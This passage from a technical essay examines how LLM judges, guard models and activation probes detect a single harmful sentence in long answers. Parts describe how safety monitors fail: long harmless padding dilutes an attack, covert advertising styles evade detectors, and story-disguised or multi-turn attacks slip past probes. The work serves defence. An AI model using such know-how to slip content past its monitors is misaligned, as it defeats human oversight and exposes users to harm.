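False alarms add up across sentences as they do across critical criteria, and an answer usually has more sentences than critical criteria. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean sentences, and an error on one sentence doesn't change the chance of an error on another. The chance that it flags none of the 40 sentences in a clean answer is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so it would fail about 33% of clean answers of that length.

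For n segments and a false alarm rate of f per segment, the rate for the whole answer is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To wrongly fail only 5% of clean answers with 40 one-sentence segments, the judge can wrongly flag only about 0.13% of clean sentences, or one in about 780. If each answer is split into eight longer segments instead, the judge can wrongly flag 0.64% of the clean segments.

The result looks worse once we allow for how rare violations are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain one violation each, and the judge flags 85% of violating sentences and 1% of clean ones. It would flag about nine of the 10 violating answers. It would also flag about 328 of the 990 clean answers, because a false alarm on any sentence flags the whole answer. Only about 3% of the flagged answers would contain a violation, so a reviewer would read about 37 of them for each violation found.

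Assuming that false alarms are independent is pessimistic, though not extreme. A judge that is too strict about medicines might wrongly flag five sentences in one answer and none in the next four. Such clustering means that fewer clean answers fail. With a 1% false alarm rate per sentence, the share of clean answers that fail could range from 1%, if the false alarms all fall in the same few answers, to 40%, if no two fall in the same answer.

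Chen and colleagues measured how often their six guards flagged safe texts when they split them without routing:

| Text length | 64-word windows | 128-word windows | 256-word windows | 512-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 words | 30.8% | 24.9% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| 4,000 words | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,000 words | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

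With 64-word windows, a 250-word text has four windows and a 1,000-word text has 16. The rise from 21.8% to 30.8% is what we would expect if each extra window independently had about a 1% chance of a false alarm. At that rate, the guards would flag more than 99% of safe texts at 32,000 words, which have 512 windows. They flagged 75.5%, so false alarms seem to cluster in particular texts or in the guards that flag more often.

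These rates could be too high or too low for ordinary use. Some of the safe samples came from tests designed to look harmful, which would raise the rates. But the researchers had also removed any filler that a panel of guards flagged, which would lower them, because ordinary text isn't screened this way.

The table also suggests that F1 is a poor measure for choosing window size. At 1,000 words, 64-word windows had a slightly higher F1 than 512-word windows (79.9% versus 77.8%) but nearly twice the false alarm rate. The difference in F1 looks small because 58% of the benchmark's texts were unsafe, leaving relatively few safe texts to flag by mistake.

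The published averages imply that splitting with routing raised recall from roughly 53% to 84% and the false alarm rate from 17% to 29%. In a more realistic mix, with only one unsafe text in 100, precision would be about 3% with or without splitting, and F1 would fall slightly, from about 6% to 5%. Splitting would still catch 31 more of every 100 unsafe texts, which may well justify the extra false alarms if the harm is serious.

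### Checking the flagged segments again

The simplest response is to check the flagged segments again, as in the coffee chatbot study, perhaps with a stronger judge that sees the whole answer. In the example of 1,000 answers, the first judge would flag about 410 of 40,000 sentences, so the second check would add about 1% more calls.

Suppose the second judge confirms 90% of the real violations and rejects 95% of the false alarms. About 20 clean answers would still fail, down from 328, and the system would catch seven or eight of the ten violations. About 28% of the remaining flags would be right, compared with 3% before.

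This assumes that the second judge doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If both mistake "children's paracetamol" for a dangerous drug, the second will confirm the false alarm. Because the second judge checks only what the first one flags, the first should have the lower threshold for flagging a violation.

A person can also do the second check. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 mini score each sentence of a medical summary five times for whether the source supported it, then flagged sentences with low average scores for a clinician to review. Across five kinds of summary, the system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of those that a larger model labelled unsupported. On 46 documents labelled by clinicians, it caught 88% of the sentences they found unsupported.

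The published rates imply that between a fifth and a half of the flagged sentences were actually unsupported. That is reasonable for a list of sentences to double-check, but far too inaccurate for rejecting a whole summary over a single flag. The average summary had between one and eight flags, so such a rule would have rejected a great many of them.

### Setting the threshold for whole answers

A judge that returns scores also needs a threshold for flagging a segment. If the developer sets it by the false alarm rate per segment, even a 1% rate can fail many clean answers when the answers are long. The developer can instead set the threshold by the share of clean answers that fail.

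To set the threshold, the developer runs the judge on, say, 1,000 clean answers and records the highest segment score in each. If 5% of clean answers may fail, the threshold goes just above the 51st highest of these scores, so that only the top 50 answers fail. The developer doesn't need to assume that errors on different segments are independent, because the scores already reflect any clustering.

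De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, which evaluates monitors that score every token while a model writes. Their monitors watch for answers that fall into endless repetition. They choose the lowest threshold, τ, that satisfies:

number of healthy answers with any alarm ≤ β × number of healthy answers

β is the acceptable share of false alarms, usually 5% in their tests. This τ is unrelated to the one in attention sharpening. Some of these answers have 4,096 tokens, so a monitor has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, but the rule counts each answer only once.

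Bedi and colleagues also set their threshold for whole documents, but they limited misses instead of false alarms. They aimed for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence that the system hadn't flagged. In tests on new summaries, the average was between 6% and 13%. Limiting misses makes sense if a clinician will read the flags, but if each flag blocks an answer, it makes more sense to limit false alarms.

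A stricter threshold also misses more violations, and it may not work as intended on new kinds of text. In one test, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, chose thresholds that produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the form of the requests and the source material changed, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

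A single threshold also wrongly fails long answers more often. If a judge's false alarm rate is 0.13% per sentence and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 1% of clean answers with 10 sentences, 5% with 40, and 14% with 120. Training a model with this judge would teach it to write short answers, the reverse of the usual length bias. Separate thresholds for different lengths would help.

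### Overlapping the windows

Overlap between windows mainly prevents mistakes at the boundaries, where one window might end with "half an adult" and the next begin with "aspirin will bring the temperature down." NVIDIA recommends overlap so that the judge can evaluate complete sentences and decide more consistently. Overlap should therefore reduce both misses and the false alarms that fragments cause.

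But overlap also increases the number of checks. A 900-word answer needs eight windows of 128 words without overlap, and 14 if each window starts halfway through the previous one. If one flagged window is enough to fail the answer, each of the six extra windows is another chance for a false alarm.

The developer could instead fail an answer only if the judge flags the same text in two overlapping windows. This would reduce false alarms but miss any violation that the judge catches in only one window. De Negri and colleagues examine a related rule, which requires several consecutive flags before an alarm. That rule suits repetition, which continues once it starts, better than the aspirin sentence, which is only 13 words long.

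*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a guard trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, it scores one window from the start and one from the end, and takes the higher score wherever they overlap. The two windows cover about twice the training length. In an answer much longer than that, they wouldn't meet, and the guard wouldn't score the middle.

### The cost in calls and tokens

How much extra text the judge has to read depends mostly on how much context accompanies each segment. Suppose the instructions and the parent's question take up 500 tokens and the fever answer takes up 1,200. These are the costs, leaving out what the judge writes:

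| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens read with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Eight windows, without the rest of the answer | 8 | 5,200 | 1,700 |
| 40 sentences, without the rest of the answer | 40 | 21,200 | 1,700 |
| 40 sentences, each with the whole answer | 40 | 69,200 | 2,900 |

With caching, the software processes the shared beginning of the prompts once and reuses the result. This helps focus sentence prompting most, because without caching the software processes the same answer 40 times. The last column counts only text the software processes for the first time, so it somewhat overstates the real saving.

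The length of a judge's output can affect running time more than the length of its input, because language models generally spend most of their running time producing output. Forty one-word verdicts take little time, but 40 explanations of 50 tokens each come to 2,000 tokens. Domhan and Zhu found that focus sentence prompting took two to four and a half times as long as checking the whole text. Much of the extra time went into describing extra errors, and both methods marked about the same number of errors per second.

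In *LongGuard*, routed splitting, including its initial check of the whole text, processed 2.0 times as many tokens as a single check at 1,000 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,000. Attention sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many as a single check, which was fewer than routed splitting for all but the shortest texts.

Checking an answer while a model is still writing it requires a choice between speed and safety. Larger segments mean fewer checks but a longer wait before each one. By default, NVIDIA's software shows each segment to the user before checking it, so the parent could read the aspirin sentence before the judge flagged it. A developer can reverse the order, but the parent would then wait for each check before seeing the next part of the answer.

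## Can a judge be trained to find the violating passage?

Developers can train a judge to react to one bad sentence among 40, rather than making its task easier by splitting the answer into segments. Several groups have tried this since 2025, and their detectors do well on fairly short answers. It is much less clear whether the training still helps when the bad sentence is in a long text.

### What a label teaches

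Many guard models learn from examples that carry one label per answer. An "unsafe" label on the fever answer doesn't show that the 23rd sentence is responsible. The model might learn this by comparing many answers, if enough of them recommend aspirin for toddlers. But if the unsafe answers in the training data also tend to mention doses, it could learn to react to doses and still score well on a test drawn from the same data.

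Finer labels remove much of this ambiguity, but they are harder to get:

| Label | What it records for the aspirin answer | How developers can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One "unsafe" | A vote among people or existing guard models |
| Sentence | 39 "safe" and one "unsafe" | A person or a language model reads each sentence |
| Token | About 1,183 "safe" and 17 "unsafe" | A rule applied to the unsafe sentences, or a record of what somebody inserted |

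### A monitor that scores every token

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a "streaming content monitor", which scores each token of an answer while another model is still writing it. To get token labels for about 29,000 answers, they had a language model split each answer into sentences and label the sentences. They dropped answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label on the whole answer, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

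In the aspirin sentence, this rule would mark "aspirin", but also "bring" and "temperature", which are harmless in the rest of the answer. The token labels are in effect sentence labels applied to each content word. Li and colleagues also tried two methods that label harmful words more directly. One picked out words to which an uncensored model assigned a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did, and the other had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the answer harmless. Monitors trained on those labels did worse, with F1 scores of 90% and 93%, compared with 98% for the cruder rule.

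During training, the monitor also predicts whether the whole answer is harmful. An extra term in the training objective ties the two predictions together:

agreement = 1 − a + a × t

Here *a* is the predicted probability that the answer is harmful, and *t* is the highest score of any token. If *a* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.2, the agreement is 0.28. If *t* rises to 0.9, the agreement is 0.91. Training pushes the agreement towards 1, which penalizes the monitor for calling an answer harmful without finding a harmful token. One high-scoring token is enough for high agreement, which suits a localized violation.

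In use, the monitor stops the answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens. Four worked best for the monitors at all three sizes the researchers tried. They compared each monitor with a guard of the same size that had learned only from answer labels. These are the results for the largest models, with 7 billion parameters:

| Training and use | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
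|---|---|---|
| Answer labels, reading the complete answer | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Answer labels, checking the unfinished answer after every token | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Token labels and answer labels, checking after every token | 97.2% | 2.3% |

A guard trained only on complete answers raises far too many alarms on unfinished ones. The new training fixed that, but it did not clearly make the monitor's verdicts better than those of a guard that waits for the end. At 1.5 billion parameters, the guard that read complete answers caught 98.3% of harmful answers and the monitor caught 98.0%, both with false alarm rates of about 2%. The monitor's main advantage is speed, since it stopped a harmful answer after 18% of the tokens on average.

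That speed is also a reason to doubt that the monitor would detect the aspirin. The harmful answers in the data averaged 21 sentences, and nearly half of those sentences were harmful. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers were responses to harmless questions. The monitor also receives the question as input, so it can often predict harm from a malicious request and the first few words of a compliant reply. The parent's question is harmless, and the aspirin comes more than halfway through the answer. An alarm in the first 18% of that answer would come before the violation and would be correct only by chance.

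Li and colleagues scored the monitor's verdicts on answers, not the tokens it flagged, so we don't know how often it stopped at a harmful sentence. Mittal and Arike asked judges to name the faulty step, and a similar test of the monitor would measure this.

Token scores could also help train the chatbot, by penalizing the harmful words in a bad answer more than the rest. Li and colleagues tried this and had GPT-4.1 grade the results from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least harmful. For emotional harm, the chatbot scored 7.2, compared with 2.6 after ordinary training on whole answers. For physical harm, which is closer to the aspirin case, it scored 3.9, compared with 5.7 after ordinary training, and was no better than before training.

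### Learning from answers cut short

For each unsafe answer, the training data in *SentGuard* (June 2026) records the earliest sentence that contains unsafe evidence. The researchers then cut the answer off at several points and label each version safe if it ends before that sentence and unsafe if it includes it.

The first 22 sentences of the fever answer would be a safe example, and the first 23 would be an unsafe one. The two examples differ only in the aspirin sentence, so their labels identify it almost as directly as marking the sentence would.

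The resulting dataset, StreamSafe, has about 62,000 full and partial conversations. Its eight categories of harm include violence, crime and self-harm, but none clearly covers well-meant medical mistakes. The software splits text at commas as well as full stops, so the "sentences" are short, averaging about 10 tokens.

Adding the partial answers to the training data helped the guard catch unsafe answers much earlier. On WildGuardTest, an existing safety benchmark, it caught 89% of unsafe answers within the first two pieces, up from 61%. On StreamSafe, the share rose from 67% to 90%. The paper argues that a lower threshold doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it persists later in the answers. But the paper doesn't report false alarms for the guard trained only on full answers, so we can't rule out that the new guard simply flags more readily.

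On complete answers, the finished guard was hardly better than its competitors. Its F1 averaged 88.7% across five benchmarks, compared with 88.5% for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard twice its size.

Across the same benchmarks, *SentGuard* caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two pieces and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The false alarm rate ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2%, depending on the benchmark. This is a fairly strict measure, because a single flag anywhere in a safe answer counts as a false alarm.

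However, these are the first two pieces of the answer, about 20 tokens in total, not the first two after the violation begins. Either most of the unsafe test answers must have been recognizably unsafe almost from the first line, or the guard correctly guessed what would follow. Neither case resembles an answer that gives 22 sentences of good advice followed by a bad one.

The guard adds little delay because it checks each piece of the answer while the chatbot writes the next. The software holds back each piece until the guard approves it. A check takes 36 milliseconds on average. For a 160-token answer in 16 pieces, pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds, while overlapping the checks with the writing adds only 36, for the last piece. At 320 tokens per second, the chatbot writes faster than the guard can check, and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds.

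If the fever answer had 120 such pieces, pausing for each check would add more than four seconds, while overlapping would still add very little. Checks probably take longer as the answer grows, so these estimates are a little low. This arrangement would also keep the aspirin sentence from the parent if the guard detected it, unlike software that shows the text before checking it.

### Hidden advertising

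Advertising is a better test of finding one bad sentence, because an advertisement can easily be the only thing wrong with an answer. It is also the best available stand-in for the FeverGuard pitch. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) used 44,727 answers from search chatbots. Language models had inserted an advertisement into 13,996 of them, much as researchers plant errors to test judges. Token-level tags mark the words that name the product, those that name the advertiser, and the rest of the advertisement.

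Heineking and colleagues trained seven detectors on this material. Three were trained to detect whether either sentence in a pair contained an advertisement. Two took the whole answer as input and were trained to tag each token. The other two, a random forest and a support-vector machine, used the words of one sentence at a time and were simple enough to run on a phone.

The researchers then imagined an advertiser who changes style to avoid detection. They rewrote the advertisements in the 1,904 test answers that had one, making them either overt or covert, and either emotional or rational. The FeverGuard pitch is overt and emotional, since it names the product, tells the parent to order it and works through fear. A covert, rational version might read, "A FeverGuard patch takes her temperature overnight without waking her." The researchers also changed the models that wrote the advertisements.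 These are the shares of advertisements that the detectors caught, with the newer models writing both of the new styles:

| Detector | Original style | Overt and emotional | Covert and rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, tagging tokens | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| BERT, tagging tokens | 98.3% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
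| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | 81.2% | 72.4% | 50.8% |

Only the ModernBERT token tagger stayed reliable in every condition. In its worst condition, it missed 22 of 1,904 advertisements, compared with 3 in the original style. Calculated from its precision, it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 clean answers, a false alarm rate of roughly 0.2%. If 10 in 1,000 answers contained an advertisement, about four in five of its flags would be correct, a far higher share than for the guards in the previous section if violations were equally rare.

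ModernBERT did much better with token labels than with sentence pairs, scoring 98.9% versus 80.8% on the hardest style. But the token tagger also saw the whole answer, while the sentence-pair version saw two sentences at a time. Heineking and colleagues suggest that this context helped because the model could connect a glowing adjective with a product named elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the context.

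Detecting that an answer contains an advertisement was also easier than marking its exact location. When ModernBERT had to tag every word of the product, the advertiser and the remaining text correctly, its F1 fell to between 69% and 82%. This measure is harsh because one extra word counts as a failure. A rough location is enough for a reviewer, but an ad blocker that deletes the marked words needs the exact boundaries.

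These results are encouraging for detecting the FeverGuard pitch, which is in the easiest style. They are weaker evidence about manipulation that sells nothing, such as "Parents who wait always regret it", which contains no product or advertiser to tag. The advertisements were also inserted into finished answers, and a detector may partly rely on signs of the insertion. Those signs would be missing if a chatbot favoured a sponsor from its first word, a case Heineking and colleagues want to test next.

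A good score on familiar examples can be misleading. In an earlier attempt, *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on an older version of the dataset. It was about 98% accurate on held-out answers but failed on subtler advertisements, so they added two kinds of difficult example to the training data: indirect advertisements for real products, and neutral descriptions of products that advertise nothing. Without the neutral descriptions, a detector could succeed by flagging every brand name. A judge of medical advice would need similar examples. Its training data should include "Never give aspirin to a child under 16" as a safe sentence, or the judge may just learn to flag the word "aspirin".

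### Reading the model's internal states

The detectors described so far take text as input. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that instead takes a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. To score a token, the simplest probe multiplies each of that token's numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results.

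The developer then has to turn hundreds or thousands of token scores into one verdict, a step called pooling. Suppose the probe flags an answer whose pooled score is above zero. In the fever answer, the 17 tokens of the aspirin sentence score 4 each and the other 1,183 score −2. A clean answer of the same length has a single stray token that scores 4, perhaps the word "overdose" in a warning, and the rest score −2. Three kinds of pooling give these results:

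| Pooling | Aspirin answer | Clean answer with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 |
| Highest mean of any 10 tokens in a row | 4 | −1.4 |

The mean misses the aspirin violation for the same reason that an average over 40 sentences does. The maximum catches it but also flags the clean answer. The rolling mean flags only the violation, because real violations usually cover several tokens in a row, unlike stray high scores.

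Another option is attention pooling, which takes a weighted average using weights that the probe learns to calculate from the internal states. A long text can dilute this average too, as it dilutes attention inside a guard model.

### When the mean works and when it fails

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of pooling for probes on the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on synthetic examples to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and dialogues.

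Attention pooling and the mean were among the best methods, while the maximum and the rolling mean were generally worse. This seems to conflict with the worked example because the probes were detecting something different: whether a conversation is high-stakes, which often depends on the whole conversation. The parent's question about a toddler with a fever is high-stakes whatever the chatbot recommends, and nearly every sentence of the answer reflects that. Averaging is a sensible way to measure a quality that is present throughout the text.

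The probes used about a millionth of the compute of separate language models doing the same job, but they weren't accurate enough to use alone. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

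Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, looked for something much more local. Their probes read the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch users asking for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes learned only from short prompts. The researchers then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by adding large amounts of harmless code to a request. They also tested three Gemini models as ordinary prompted judges:

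| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, maximum (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe, attention within rolling 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

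The mean failed almost completely, as the worked example suggests. This maximum-based probe failed in the other direction, by flagging too many long harmless prompts. It flagged only 1.1% of short harmless prompts, but a million tokens are far more likely to include one high score. Another maximum-based probe did better but still flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, which would be far too many for a popular chatbot. The rolling windows mostly avoided both problems without any long training examples.

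Pooling solves only the problem of length. The probe with rolling windows still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Does training on small pieces survive long text?

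A judge trained to label individual tokens can still be affected by dilution. Qwen3Guard-Stream judges each token as it arrives, yet its recall at the strict setting fell from 85% to 18% in the long-text tests by Chen and colleagues.

The likely reason is that a token's internal state isn't local. When the classifier reads the state for "aspirin", attention has already mixed in information from everything before it. A token label marks what the model should flag, but it doesn't give the model practice at keeping the relevant information distinct among thousands of harmless words. If the classifier can't withdraw a flag, text after the violation can't hide it, but text before it still can. In the aspirin example, 22 of the 39 harmless sentences come before the violation.

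The training examples were also short. Li and colleagues used harmful answers that averaged a little over 400 words, less than half the length of the fever answer, and capped training texts at 4,096 tokens. *SentGuard* had a cap of 2,048 tokens, and its test answers averaged 160. Neither study tested its guard at the lengths where Qwen3Guard-Stream failed.

The Gemini study has the best evidence that long training examples help. Adding them cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, while false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the internal states of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. A probe with better pooling, trained on short examples, had nearly the same overall error as the probe with long training (2.6% compared with 2.4%).

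That comparison tested only one kind of harm in users' prompts, using a small probe on a model whose weights stayed fixed. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's answers to future work. None of these studies trained a full guard on long answers with one bad sentence each and compared it with the same guard trained on short ones.

Such a study could create its labels by planting errors in long answers and marking the altered sentences. The researchers would also have to keep some kinds of violation out of the training data, for example by training the judge on unsafe medicines and testing it on false statistics and sales pitches. Otherwise, a high score might only show that the judge had learned to recognize the kinds of errors planted in training, as happened with the 98% accurate advertising classifier.

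## When does segment-by-segment checking do worse than reading the whole?

Checking an answer sentence by sentence works only if the fault lies within a single sentence. An answer can also harm or mislead through what it leaves out or how its sentences combine, and a judge that reads a harmless sentence alone can mistake it for a dangerous one. When the text is short and the judge is strong, splitting the answer has often not helped and has sometimes made verdicts worse.

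### Five ways to lose the context

Suppose the judge sees the parent's question and one sentence of the fever answer at a time.

The meaning of some sentences depends on an earlier one. If the answer says "Most homes have a packet of adult aspirin" and then "Half of one will make her more comfortable," neither sentence by itself recommends aspirin for a toddler, so a judge that checks them separately misses the violation. Separate checking can also cause a false alarm, as when "Aspirin is fine" looks like dangerous advice to a judge that hasn't read the sentence before it, "You may catch this yourself."

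Segment-by-segment checking also causes a false alarm when an answer quotes a claim and then rejects it. The answer might say, "You may hear that half an aspirin never hurt anyone," and then tell the parent to ignore this. A judge that sees only the first sentence will probably flag it.

A judge that checks one segment at a time can miss contradictions between segments. The sixth sentence might tell the parent to check the child's temperature every four hours, and the 31st might say there is no need to check it again today. Either could be reasonable advice on its own, so a judge that never sees them together has nothing to flag. Similarly, a judge that reads one turn at a time can't tell whether the coffee chatbot's customer had confirmed an order.

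Segment-by-segment checking also misses an omitted warning, such as the advice to check that ibuprofen suits the child. Asking whether each sentence contains the warning wouldn't help, because a good 40-sentence answer that gives the warning once would fail the test in the other 39 sentences.

Finally, true sentences can together leave a false impression, as in "A mother put a FeverGuard patch on her son at bedtime. By morning his fever had gone." Both sentences could be true, but together they imply that the patch cured the fever, and many fevers pass within a day or so without one. A judge that checks each sentence separately would approve both and miss the implied claim.

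Focus sentence prompting, which gives the judge the whole answer but has it evaluate one sentence, should help with the quotation and with sentences that depend on earlier ones. It might also expose the contradiction. It can't help much with the missing warning, or with the story about the patch, where the violation isn't in any single sentence.

### True facts in a misleading order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) created texts like the patch story to fool judges that check facts one at a time. They had GPT-4o mini break each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, then retell those events in a different order as if they had happened that way. If the boy's fever had fallen before his mother put on the patch, swapping those two events would make the patch seem to work.

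The researchers set each retelling's difficulty by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs, and moving the last event to the front reverses four of them, for a score of 0.4. The easiest retellings had 80% to 90% of pairs in the wrong order, and the hardest had 5% to 15%.

Each judge then scored how well a text matched the original book or transcript. A judge's accuracy was roughly how often it scored a faithful summary above a reordered one, so guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o mini got 64% when it read the whole text and 50% when it used FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each one. Splitting the text this way removed all the information that helped the judge tell the two summaries apart. Three methods that checked whole sentences got 52% to 57%. Whole-text judging wasn't good either, and its accuracy fell from 69% on the easiest retellings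 to 59% on the hardest.

Zheng and colleagues propose a method that also checks the order of events against the source, and it did better than the existing splitting methods. It wouldn't help with the patch story, because the judge would have no source that records when the fever fell.

More accurate fact-checking alone can't solve the problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. In *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, models given some context could often work out how readers would interpret a message, but they were much less reliable at identifying what made it misleading, particularly when that depended on omitted information.

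### Splitting the answer, splitting the reference or neither

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of grading an answer against a reference:

- Split the answer into claims and check each one against the reference.
- Read the answer whole, using a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
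- Split both.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite used all four methods to label each answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have several correct answers; and QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. Each question was paired with two answers. One was an exact copy of the reference answer. The other was a false answer for TruthfulQA, and half of the correct answers for ASQA and QAMPARI.

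To make the comparison fair, Zhang gave each judge the same material in the same layout, with instructions of similar detail, and required a single reply. The length of the reply could vary. The table shows how often the judges correctly labelled the incomplete or false answers, with figures for Opus, GPT-4.1 and Gemini in that order:

| Method | Incomplete answers (ASQA) | False answers (TruthfulQA) | Tokens used on ASQA, compared with reading whole |
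|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 55.5%, 16%, 12.5% | 95%, 96%, 93% | 16% to 19% more |
| Read the answer whole | 70%, 46.5%, 45.5% | 94%, 94%, 87% | – |
| Split the reference | 95%, 87%, 74.5% | 97%, 95.5%, 91.5% | 28% to 29% more |
| Split both | 80%, 61%, 52% | 96%, 96%, 93.5% | 71% to 74% more |

Splitting the answer was the worst method for incomplete answers, because a judge can confirm every claim in an answer without noticing what is missing. One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began in October 1928. The incomplete answer gave only the first date. Opus rated this answer supported when splitting it, but partially supported when reading it whole. On QAMPARI's lists, reading the answer whole also gave 2 to 7 points higher overall accuracy than splitting it.

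Segment-by-segment checking still did worse after Zhang added completeness to the prompt for splitting the answer, which hadn't originally mentioned it. With the revised prompt, Opus got 78% of a 50-answer sample right, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the whole-answer prompt. Allowing longer replies didn't close the gap either.

On TruthfulQA, judges did slightly better when they split the answer than when they read it whole. The difference was clear for Gemini and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a fourth judge tested with only those two methods. Some of this advantage may not matter in practice. For example, one answer claimed that you have to drive on the right, but the reference said it depends on the country. Opus labeled the answer unsupported after splitting it and partially supported after reading it whole. A developer who accepts only fully supported answers would reject it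 either way.

### When the reference is poor

Zhang also tested damaged references on samples of 40 or 50 answers, with Opus and GPT-4.1 as judges. Cutting each reference to roughly its first sentence had no effect on TruthfulQA, but it lowered accuracy on ASQA by 20 to 24 points, whether the judge split the answer or read it whole. With no reference, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% on TruthfulQA and between 26% and 48% on ASQA.

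Part of the ASQA drop comes from the scoring. If the shortened reference contains only the first half of the information, a judge can't be expected to detect that an answer with the same half is incomplete, but the test still counts "supported" as wrong.

Replacing the reference with one from another example changed 34% to 50% of the ASQA verdicts but at most 5% of the TruthfulQA verdicts. The small effect on TruthfulQA is odd, because removing the reference there did so much damage.

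A complete reference can cause the opposite problem. Zhang labelled 60 answers and disagreed with the test's labels on nine, all from ASQA. The test's labels marked these nine as incomplete, but Zhang considered them good enough. Judged by Zhang's labels, splitting the answer worked best for all three judges and splitting the reference worked worst, although the two methods differed by at most four answers.

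Judges that split the reference also labelled only 19% to 36% of 100 model-written answers complete. Some of those answers were probably incomplete, but a judge that checks answers about fever against every line of an NHS page would fail many good ones. To catch missing warnings, the judge needs a short list of the ones that matter.

### Does splitting still help?

These results are compatible with the large gains that Chen and colleagues measured with guard models. Zhang's answers were short and the judge saw everything in one request, so there was little dilution for splitting to reduce. But the results are evidence against the broader idea that listing an answer's claims makes any judgement more careful.

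Splitting a short text can still help when the fault is a false statement. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, had a judge compare each sentence of a chatbot's response with other models' responses to the same question, and failed the response if they contradicted any sentence. This caught 53% of the responses that contained errors, compared with 32% when the judge assessed each response as a whole. Precision was 84% with splitting and 88% without.

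Splitting can also hurt a strong judge more than a weak one. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried three ways of splitting short claims from Wikipedia. Splitting lowered a fairly strong checker's balanced accuracy from 80% to between 71% and 77%, depending on the method. A weaker checker started at 55% and ended between 52% and 57%. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. These checkers are all old, but current judges are stronger, so splitting short claims is less likely to help them.

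In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims improved results only when the judge had separate evidence for each piece. When the judge had the same general evidence for every piece, splitting brought no reliable gain and sometimes made results worse.

Hu and colleagues' method of combining scores would also miss the aspirin. They took the harmonic mean of the scores and passed anything above 0.5. One low score pulls this mean down sharply only when there are few scores. Three claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.30, which fails, but 39 claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.75, which passes.

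### Errors made by the splitting step

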